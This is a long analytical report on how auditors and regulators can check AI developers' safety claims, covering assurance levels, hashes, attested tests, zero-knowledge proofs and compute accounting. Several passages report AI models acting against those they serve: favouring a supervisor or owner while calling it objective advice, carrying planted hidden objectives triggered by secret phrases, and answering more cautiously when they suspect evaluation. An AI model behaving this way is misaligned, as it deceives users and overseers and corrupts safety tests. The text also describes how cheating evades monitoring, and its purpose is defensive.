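One reader of Banerjee's essay objected that "loyalty" is hard to apply to language models, which lack the continuity of a person. The definition holds up fairly well against this objection, because it requires only that the model's behaviour favours the principal and that others can't see this, whatever is happening inside the model.

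Models can favour someone without anybody having planned it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its origin. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models that reported to a supervisor inside an organisation. The models made recommendations that favoured the supervisor's own interests, and often presented them as objective business advice. An investigator who finds that a model favours its developer's chief executive therefore still has to show that somebody intended it to.

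Banerjee thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, which nobody introduces deliberately. An investigator can test for loyalty to particular people, and he counts only about 25 high-priority candidates, or 500 to 2,000 including every insider with access to training. Models from different companies can check each other's work, since one principal is unlikely to have compromised all of them. Defenders may be able to copy an attacker's procedure and learn what traces it leaves, though he calls this a weak claim. Companies can also monitor the instructions that staff give to AI researchers and lock out any culprit they catch.

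Some of these advantages disappear if the culprit runs the company. A chief executive may control the logs of staff instructions and is much harder to lock out than a researcher. Comparing models from different companies still works, because a customer can do it without the developer's permission. But Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not build a more capable model than the rest, which would leave no equal to compare it with.

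Banerjee and Aarne propose four lines of defence: securing the computers used for training, tracing and checking the training data, examining the finished model, and monitoring it in use to block harmful actions. They consider all four underdeveloped. They want US intelligence agencies to test developers' security by attacking it, and developers and security agencies to share information about threats. Forethought, a research organisation, lists measuring how well existing defences work against secret loyalties as an open research task. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* reports that hidden objectives are difficult to detect from outside at present. It cites an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had access to the model's weights (its learned parameters) and training data.

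### How likely is malice among leading developers?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how likely this is. Banerjee and Aarne judge that states are the most likely to tamper with a model and that insiders are moderately likely to, but they give no probabilities. Tom Davidson of Forethought puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. His estimate is one researcher's judgement, and it includes coups that involve no secret loyalty, such as those by people with exclusive access to powerful AI.

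Routine fabrication of test results seems unlikely at the leading developers. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, and Anthropic reported that its 5.2 models often suspected they were being evaluated. A company that made up its results would have little reason to invent results like these, unless it wanted to look candid. Fabrication would also require silence from staff who have been willing to talk to reporters. But Volkswagen had many employees too, and prosecutors described a conspiracy there that lasted nearly ten years. Theranos and Enron don't help much in estimating the odds, because they are famous for being frauds and nobody has counted the comparable companies that were honest.

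Even if malice is rare, it can account for much of the danger that remains after testing. Suppose 1,000 claims that a model is safe include 50 that are false through honest error and 5 that are fabricated. A check catches 90% of the errors but only 20% of the fabrications, because the fabricators prepared for it. That leaves 5 errors and 4 fabrications. Fabrications made up one in eleven of the false claims before the check and almost half of those that remain. These numbers are invented, but the fabricated share of false claims rises whenever a check catches a larger proportion of errors than of fabrications.

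Undetected fabrications may also do more harm than undetected errors. A model that solves 26 tasks instead of 19 is dangerous if somebody happens to misuse it, but when a model has a hidden objective, somebody already intends to misuse it.

How often developers act maliciously also depends on how they are checked. Volkswagen's engineers cheated on a test whose schedule they could read in advance, and the EPA didn't announce that it would screen for defeat devices until a week after it accused the company. A regulator that skips such checks because fraud is rare makes fraud more attractive. This is a reason to keep some checks that don't rely on the developer's word, which doesn't require treating every developer as a liar.

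## Which safeguards fail against which kind of developer?

An auditor who wants to rule out lying needs more time, access and money than one who only wants to catch mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, and describe what each higher level requires and what assurance it adds. At AAL-1, the auditor largely trusts what the developer says, while an AAL-4 audit should be reliable even if a well-funded developer does everything it can to cheat.

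| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Rough cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Access | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; written statements from the company | Samples of test and training logs; safety cases; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Model weights and training data; internal messages about safety; anything else the auditor asks for | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice |
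| Main methods | The auditor's own hazard tests; a few interviews | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Attestation; destructive testing of sample hardware; several independent audit teams |
| Can detect | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Sloppiness; cherry-picked results | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large hidden training runs | Deliberate deception; even fairly small hidden training runs |
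| Can't detect | Skills that need expert elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in cryptography |
| Readiness, as of January 2026 | Achievable now | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

An auditor at each level also gets the access that the lower levels provide. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the later readiness dates depend on investment. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

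Auditors assume less about the developer at each higher level. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they still assume that the parts they sample are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expected the company to exploit every opening would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They modelled AAL-4 partly on arms control and suggest using it to check compliance with safety agreements between the US and China.

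AAL-2 relies on samples, which makes it weak against selective disclosure. Suppose a developer ran the 100 hazardous tasks twenty times, and only one run, with an attacker's tools, scored 26. An auditor who reads the logs of four runs picked at random has a 20% chance of finding it. An auditor with a register of every run could ask for that run's logs.

### How far had audits got by late 2026?

In January 2026, Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* likened AAL-1 to the outside evaluations that AI companies already used. For example, OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of GPT-5, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Several arrangements have gone further since, but placing them on the scale takes some judgement because the companies didn't design them to fit it.

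In February and March, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and explained how they monitored those models. Like AAL-2, the assessment looked beyond released products. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left, just as doctors couldn't tell which antidepressant trials were missing from the journals.

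Anthropic went further in October by giving six METR employees office space, company computers and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can demand redactions in a few predefined categories but can't veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Only METR has these terms. The biosecurity group SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

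METR's access looks like AAL-2 with some features of AAL-3. In a full AAL-3 audit, no subject would be off limits, and several auditors, paid by someone other than Anthropic, would work over several years.

OpenAI's version is narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' intentions. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons but has agreed not to do so merely because it is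 unfavourable.

*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) cites critics who complain that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat and can speak freely only with pre-approved staff. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo's work may well reach AAL-2 on its four claims, but that would not make it an AAL-2 audit of OpenAI.

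The best arrangements had therefore reached roughly AAL-2 by late 2026, and none had reached AAL-3. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX may soon follow. Along with OpenAI and Anthropic, they have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by December 31. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

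### Nine safeguards against five grades

The table covers nine safeguards separately. Some are parts of an audit, and others, such as lawsuits, work outside it. "Continuous monitoring" means outsiders watch tests, training and use as they happen. Entries marked with a dagger (†) rest on a source or a documented case, and the rest are inferences from how each grade of developer goes wrong.

| Safeguard | Careless developer | Pressured developer | Convenient reasoning | Selective disclosure | Malicious developer |
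|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Fails: it believes its error | Fails: it calls thin work adequate | Fails: it believes its conclusion | Fails: every statement is true† | Fails: it lies† |
| Published framework | Fails: a limit doesn't correct a wrong score | Partly: helps if it fixes the amount of testing | Partly: helps if it defines success beforehand | Partly: helps if it lists the results to publish | Fails: the developer can secretly ignore it |
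| Safety case | Fails: the argument is valid but the score is wrong | Partly: the developer must defend how hard its testers tried† | Fails: the author starts from the conclusion† | Fails: the author picks the evidence | Fails: the author invents the evidence |
| Outside testing | Works: a retest exposes the error† | Partly: a short retest misses the same skills† | Works: new graders have no stake in the score | Partly: exposes a lucky run but not a missing condition | Partly: the developer can rig a test it expects† |
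| Document review and interviews | Works: the logs show the fault† | Works: the test plan shows the cuts† | Partly: reviewers have to ask about the grading | Partly: reviewers have to find the missing run† | Fails: the developer forges or destroys records† |
| Continuous monitoring | Works: outsiders see what changed after the test† | Works: outsiders see testing stop early† | Partly: outsiders have to question the recount | Works: outsiders see every run† | Partly: the developer may tamper with the monitoring† |
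| Attestation | Fails: it proves that a faulty test ran | Partly: it proves how much testing took place, not how much was needed | Partly: it preserves the first count, not the right reading of it | Works if it covers every run† | Works unless the developer finds a new way to cheat† |
| Whistleblowing | Fails: nobody knows of the error | Works: the testers know what they skipped† | Fails: nobody sees anything to report | Works: staff know about the missing run | Partly: those who know may be few, or guilty |
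| Liability | Partly: it encourages checks but can't supply skill | Works if the penalty outweighs the time saved | Partly: it has to punish errors as well as lies | Partly: the law may reach half-truths but not silence† | Partly: a 1974 settlement didn't stop Volkswagen† |

Most of the daggers from outside testing to attestation rest on what Brundage and colleagues predict each AAL would detect, since nobody has run an audit at the top two levels. Volkswagen's emissions fraud supplies or supports several entries in the last column. The safety case entries rest on the template by Goemans and colleagues and on Leveson's charge of confirmation bias, which other safety engineers dispute. The remaining daggers rest on Milgrom's truthful but selective salesman, the Supreme Court's Macquarie ruling, and the New York Times report of OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring.

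The framework row has little evidence behind it, because outsiders mostly study what developers promise in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based partly on practice in industries such as nuclear power and finance. These scores can show that a developer has promised too little, but a developer could earn a high score with promises it doesn't keep.

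Outside testing complements whistleblowing because it works best against careless developers and convenient reasoning, where nobody inside knows that the score is wrong. Whistleblowing works best against pressure and selective disclosure, which some staff know about, but they also have to feel safe enough to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

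### Why safeguards don't form a ladder

A safeguard that stops a developer who lies can still fail against a less dishonest one, as the example of the 100 hazardous tasks shows. Safeguards therefore can't be ranked by the worst developer they can withstand.

Suppose the five false 19s come, in the order of the columns below, from a crashed tool, a test cut to one week, a one-sided recount, an omitted run with an attacker's tools, and a weaker model handed to outsiders. Ignoring luck, a regulator would end up with these scores, where 26 is the true one:

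| What the regulator asks for | Careless | Pressured | Convenient reasoning | Selective disclosure | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signed statement | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| A quick retest without extra tools | 26 | 19 | 26 | 19 | 19 |
| A longer retest, guided by the developer's test plan and list of runs | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 19 |
| An attested record of every run | 19 | 19 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

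The attested record exposes the malicious developer, which both retests miss, but not the careless developer, which even the quick retest catches. The careless developer's record proves that this version of the model attempted these 100 tasks with this software and solved 19, but the software was broken, so the score is wrong. Readers may even trust the wrong score more because it comes with a proof.

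A test can be faulty even if it runs without crashing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results reveal much outside the settings tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Transluce found models even adapt to whom they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. An attested log would record those answers accurately, even though they may not show how the models answer other people.

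Liability is less likely to deter the careless developer than the pressured one. Suppose three more weeks of testing would cost the pressured developer $60 million in lost sales, and its managers think that skipping them adds a 2% chance of an accident for which the company must pay. The testing is worthwhile if they expect such an accident to cost the company more than $3 billion. The careless developer believes its score is right, so it sees no added risk in skipping the testing, and no penalty is large enough to change its decision. Fear of lawsuits might lead it to hire better testers, but only if it suspects that its testing is poor.

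California's lawsuit against OpenAI seems to fault the company more for giving in to commercial pressure than for incompetence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that puts growth and speed before safety.

Heavy penalties may also weaken other safeguards. If the size of a penalty depends on what managers knew, an email asking them for three more weeks of testing is strong evidence against them. A company that fears the penalty might tell its testers to make such requests by phone. An auditor who later looked for the original test plan would find nothing, and document review would stop working against the developers it suits best. A legal duty to keep test plans and a penalty that doesn't depend on what managers knew would both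 help. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, and auditors could treat missing records the same way.

Closer access can make auditors less critical. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors can get nothing done with a million documents and mainly need access to people. But he warned that auditors who work alongside a company's staff make friends there and find it harder to criticise. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced which redactions it challenged. An embedded auditor is well placed to notice a forged log, but may come to share the team's sincere view that seven of the successes shouldn't count.

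### Higher levels include the lower checks

Defenders of the AALs can reply that this applies only to safeguards used alone. An AAL-4 auditor would have the attested logs and could also rerun the tests, read the test plan and interview the testers, so auditors should find the crashed tool at AAL-1 and every level above it. A regulator who could order a complete AAL-4 audit could catch both lies and mistakes.

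This describes the levels correctly, but nobody can order such an audit yet, and some parts of it may be ready long before the rest. A regulator might then accept attested training records alone as "AAL-4 evidence" and skip the retest.

For perhaps $5 million, a regulator could buy a year of AAL-4 for one developer or about ten AAL-1 audits. If most false safety claims are honest errors, the ten audits will probably find more of them, but they will miss fabrications.

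An auditor at any level can include a lower-level check and still do it badly, for example by running a poorly designed test. Brundage and colleagues concede that even AAL-3 could miss unknown weaknesses in the best current alignment techniques. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs the same range of expertise as the team that built the model, role for role. A team chosen mainly to expose fraud might confirm that every log is genuine without noticing that the hacking tasks were too easy to fail.

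## Which technical methods can check a developer's claims without trusting it?

A developer that reports a score of 19 on the 100 hazardous tasks usually also implies that the model it sells is the one it tested, that the test really ran, and that the safeguards in its system card are switched on. A government might also want to know whether the developer has secretly trained a second, more dangerous model. Computer scientists have methods for checking all four points with much less reliance on the developer's word, though only some are ready to use.

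### Is this the model that was tested?

A hash function turns any file, such as a model's weights, into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. A developer that publishes the hash of its weights before a test commits itself to one exact version of the model without revealing it. Anyone who later gets access to the released file can hash it and check the result against the published hash. This check would have exposed the careless developer that tested a version in March and released a later one.

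A customer who sees only the model's answers can't compute the hash, so someone has to compute it on the machines that serve customers. A matching hash also doesn't show how the developer made the model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that nobody can repeat a training run and get exactly the same file, so an auditor can't confirm a training record by reproducing the hash.

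Another problem is that developers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs more cheaply, which changes the hash even if nobody has tampered with the model. An auditor can compress the tested model too and compare the two files, but the results differ slightly between machines even without tampering. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) tried a simple check that counts how many weights differ by an unusually large amount. It caught every model in which the researchers had altered at least 0.2% of the weights. In a model with 7 billion weights, somebody could alter almost 14 million and stay below that level.

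An outsider without the file can compare behaviour instead. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt gives different answers and one mismatch doesn't show that two models differ. The outsider collects many answers from the tested model and the public one, then calculates how likely the observed difference would be if the models were the same. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the original weights. Some of those deviations may have been innocent, since compression can cause them.

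A few hundred requests can be enough to detect a substituted model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested all 240 ways that one of 16 models could secretly replace another. With 250 requests per check, the method distinguished honest service from substitution in every pair, including models from the same family. An examiner could record a fingerprint of the model it tests, then send the same requests to the public product from ordinary accounts that the developer can't recognise. This would probably expose a malicious developer that gave the examiner a weaker model, as long as the product's filters don't change the answers.

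Substitution is harder to detect if the developer uses the other model only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls a small share of substituted answers the hard case, and the one that matters economically, because the provider saves money while most answers stay genuine. If the share is 2%, only about five of 250 answers come from the wrong model. The auditor also has to allow for all the legitimate ways of running the right model. A hidden objective is even harder to find by comparing answers, because a model that misbehaves only when it reads a secret phrase answers everything else normally.

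A cooperating provider can make the comparison much more precise by sharing the random numbers that the model used to choose its words. The auditor then reruns the prompt with the same numbers and should get nearly the same text. *DiFR* (2025) used this method to distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens (words or parts of words).

The rerun matches only approximately because chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. A cheating provider could blame small differences on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) largely removes that excuse. Its reruns matched to the last digit once the checker knew the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip had processed together. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software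 added numbers in an unpredictable order.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes another gap in some rerunning methods. A provider could write the text by other means and then compute the internal values that the right model would have produced for it. Passing the check would therefore not prove that the model wrote the text.

### Did the test really run?

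An attested test takes place in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change. For the 100 hazardous tasks it could work like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test program, and the developer loads it into the sealed area.
2. The processor hashes the program.
3. The program loads the model, hashes its weights, runs the 100 tasks and records the score.
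4. The processor signs both hashes and the score with a secret key that never leaves the hardware.

Anyone can check the signature with a public key from the manufacturer, then compare the hashes with those of the agreed program and the released model. The developer keeps its weights private, and the auditor can keep the tasks private. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests on such hardware with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined.

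Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics instead of the special hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights. It then expresses the model's arithmetic as a very large set of equations and proves that the committed weights satisfy them for a given input and output. A reader can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the weights.

The drawback is how long the proof takes to make. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) timed a leading system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. It took 388 seconds to prove one pass through the model. A model makes about one pass for each token it writes, so proving each pass of a 10,000-token attempt at a single hacking task would take about 45 days at that rate. Newer systems avoid much of this delay by proving a whole answer at once,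 according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

Anchuri and colleagues propose a faster method that checks a random part of the calculation. The developer again commits to the weights. When it runs the model, it also commits to every intermediate value using a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets it later reveal any one value and prove that the value hasn't changed. The checker then picks a random path through the network from one output back to the input. For every artificial neuron on the path, the developer reveals the neuron's value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them, and the checker recalculates the neuron's value.

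The researchers chose whole paths because checking single neurons didn't work well. Two related models often calculate almost the same values in their early layers and diverge only later, so a check on one early neuron usually wouldn't tell them apart.

| | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the developer | 388 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit |
| Size of the proof | 183 kilobytes | About 3.4 megabytes |
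| Time for the checker | 2.4 seconds | 12 milliseconds |
| Reveals weights and internal values | No | Yes, along the path |
| What it proves | The whole calculation | Probably not a substantially different model |

In experiments, the random-path method distinguished Llama-2-7B from its own chat version. The researchers also tried to forge intermediate values to make a wrong model pass. None of about 3.5 million forged paths came close, though the researchers don't claim that forgery is impossible. If a cheat alters one neuron in a layer of 4,096, the width of most layers in Llama-2-7B, a single path has at most a one in 4,096 chance of catching it. The method therefore suits a regulator who wants to know that a company isn't routinely swapping in a cheaper model, and who can check many answers and punish failures. It is much weaker against someone who needs to falsify one important answer.

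### Is the safeguard switched on?

A developer can truthfully describe a filter in its system card and then fail to run it. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a user check whether the filter ran for each answer. The developer puts a filter with public source code, the guardrail, into a sealed area on Amazon's cloud. The hardware hashes the guardrail before the developer loads its private agent, and every answer must pass through the guardrail. On request, the hardware signs a document that contains the hash of the guardrail and a hash of the question and answer. The user then compares these hashes with the public code and the text received.

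The researchers attacked their own system by changing a line of the guardrail, a byte of the signed document or the answer. The check caught all 210 attempts. The sealed area made the agent and its filters 25% to 38% slower, and each signed document added a tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent, but still only 19 cents an hour.

Even when a proof shows that the guardrail ran, the guardrail may have missed harmful content. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues used, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples. A malicious developer can also study the public code and practise getting harmful answers past the guardrail. The researchers therefore warn against advertising the system as "proof of safety".

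In the experiments, the agent's model and Llama Guard both ran outside the sealed area, on services that the sealed program called over the internet. The signed document shows that the program was written to make those calls, but the user still has to trust whoever answered them. A company such as Anthropic could avoid this by sealing the model and its filters together, which would require much larger secure machines. Even then, the proof would cover only the answers that came from those machines, and the company could run an unfiltered copy somewhere else.

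### Did the developer train anything else?

To rule out a secret training run, an auditor must confirm that the computing jobs the developer declared are genuine, and then that its chips had no time for another large job.

An auditor can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer keeps the run's data, code and settings, and regularly saves a snapshot of the weights. It publishes a combined hash of all the snapshots before it learns which ones the auditor will check. *OVIG* (2026) uses this order to stop a provider from changing the snapshots afterwards. The auditor picks segments of the run at random, repeats the training from the snapshot at the start of each, and compares the result with the next snapshot. The two won't match exactly, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to allow.

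If a fraction f of the segments is false, one random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − f, and k checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^k. So:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false, 298 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run, so sampling suits very large jobs. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same formula to records of a data centre's traffic. There, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that misreports 0.1% of the records.

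Sampling is unlikely to catch a developer that falsifies very few segments. If one segment in 10,000 is false, the same 298 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to rerun 9,500 segments. A malicious developer may need only one segment to, for example, teach a model to recognise seven of the hazardous tasks and fail them.

A developer can exploit this by joining the records of two different training runs, so that only the segment at the join is false. Baker and colleagues suggest checking every segment with tests that need little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. An auditor can also require a random starting point and a random order for the training data, which makes it much harder to work backwards from a finished model to a plausible record. But researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and a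 random data order is impossible when the model generates its own data during training, as in some kinds of reinforcement learning.

Rerunning also can't show that the declared data are harmless. If the developer declares the data that taught the model to fail seven tasks, and nobody notices their purpose, every segment will still match.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle verify every step of training without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes systems that combine the proofs for each step into one certificate, and calls fine-tuning, where only a small part of the model changes, the natural place to start. Full training is far harder because it is long and partly random, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The survey also describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that its answers to an auditor's questions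 about them are correct.

Compute accounting is the method for finding undeclared work. The auditor adds up the time that the declared jobs should have taken and compares it with the time the chips were running. Baker and colleagues give this formula for the time a job explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (a chip's maximum operations per hour × the share of that maximum actually achieved)

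Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^25 operations on chips that can do 10^15 per second. If the auditor assumes the chips ran at 40% of their maximum, they will calculate that the run took 6.9 million chip-hours. But if the chips ran at 50%, it took only 5.6 million. The remaining 1.4 million chip-hours would be enough for a secret run a quarter as large.

The auditor could assume 50% to be safe. An honest developer that achieves only 40% would then have 1.4 million chip-hours it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best efficiency achievable in practice and helping honest developers reach it.

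Power meters offer another way to estimate the work done, but the estimate includes operations that chips repeat to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Repeated operations can innocently explain the difference, but a dishonest developer could give the same explanation to hide another run half as large as the declared one. The auditor could also compare power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared job, though a developer might learn to imitate that pattern.

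Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would hash all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and check them at a secure site. The developer could still train a model in secret, but would have trouble getting the finished model out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128 and restricting the flow of data between groups. Each group could still answer users' text questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

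None of these methods work on chips the auditor doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part to fail as dangerous models need less computing power. It reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. Satellites reliably detect facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

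### How close are these methods to use?

Two reports, one from November 2024 and one from 2025, assess how governments could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives rough ratings of feasibility and development time, while Baker and colleagues focus on the unsolved problems.

| Method | Feasibility in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Main obstacle in one or both reports |
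|---|---|---|
| Basic tests in secure hardware | Nearly solved in theory | Today's chips may not withstand a determined attacker |
| Rerunning parts of training | Medium, 1–5 years | Forged records; a secure site that both sides trust |
| Compute accounting | Medium, under 1 year | Power use is a poor guide to the work done |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | High, under 1 year | Better methods of training across scattered chips |
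| Tamper-proof monitoring processors beside AI chips | Medium, 2–5 years | New hardware that nobody has yet mass-produced |

Research since then has made the most progress on checking a model's answers. Baker and colleagues listed chips' inconsistent results as an obstacle to checking work by rerunning it, though the problem seemed easy to control for a model's answers. Cankaya has since shown that ordinary software can reproduce those answers exactly. Proof-of-Guardrail runs on a commercial cloud, and the random-path method cuts the developer's work from minutes to milliseconds, at least for a small model. Training still can't be reproduced exactly, and the traffic-hashing device is still a design, though its inventors think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as the option that governments can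 use now.

A regulator could already require hashes, statistical comparisons and some attested tests, but it couldn't yet rely on technology alone to rule out a secret training run.

The ratings may be too pessimistic for a regulator checking a company, because both reports describe a hypothetical state that spends heavily on cheating and may have help from its chip makers and cloud providers. A national regulator can usually assume that Nvidia isn't helping an AI developer forge signatures. That assumption is weaker for Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres.

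### What still has to be trusted

An attestation can be trusted only if the hardware key that signs it stays secret. Anyone who extracts the key can sign any score, even for a test that never ran. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security chip in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's secure-computing technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip is made, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

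Separate monitoring devices reduce this dependence because their makers can design them for security instead of speed. In the traffic-hashing design, optical splitters let the developer and the auditor each observe what the device sends, so they don't need a processor they both trust, but they still have to trust the guards and cameras that stop anyone from running another cable out of the building.

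Some methods also require the public to trust the checker. Anyone can verify a signature or a zero-knowledge proof, but rerunning a developer's training requires access to its code and data, so everyone else has to take the checker's word for the result. The developer has to trust the checker not to steal the model. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing centre where the checker supplies and operates the machines while the developer controls what leaves the building.

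Someone competent also has to read the program that the hardware signs. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer's code could switch to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. If an attested test included that code, every signature would be valid, but the score would describe a model that customers rarely use.

Even a perfect proof that the released model solved 19 of the 100 tasks can't show that the test was good or that 20 was a sensible limit. Baker and colleagues make the same point about treaties: proving that a model scores below a threshold doesn't establish that the threshold is safe. Similarly, a developer could attest to every step of a weak safety case without making its conclusion any better supported.

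## When can auditors and employees be relied on to report the truth?

A hash can prove which model a developer tested, but a person still has to judge whether the test was good and whether the developer left something out. That person is usually an auditor, who may want the developer's business again, or an employee, who may want to keep their job. Even an honest auditor can adopt the client's view without noticing, and an honest employee can stay silent about a problem they know about.

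### How honest auditors drift

US companies that sell shares to the public must have outside accountants check their financial reports. But the companies hire, pay and fire these auditors, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out. In 2002, after the collapse of Enron, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that most bad audits come from unconscious bias, not corruption. According to a summary by accounting professor James Martin, they cited evidence that people can't control such biases even when they try.

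Auditors are biased by the same motivated reasoning that turned 26 successes into 19 in the recount, but they pick it up from their clients. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how this happens. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, and auditors often go on to work for their clients. Accounting firms also sold their audit clients consulting and other services, and by 1999 such services brought in 70% of the major firms' profits. The job itself makes the bias worse, because auditors mostly approve what others propose, and people approve a self-serving proposal from somebody else more readily than they make one themselves.

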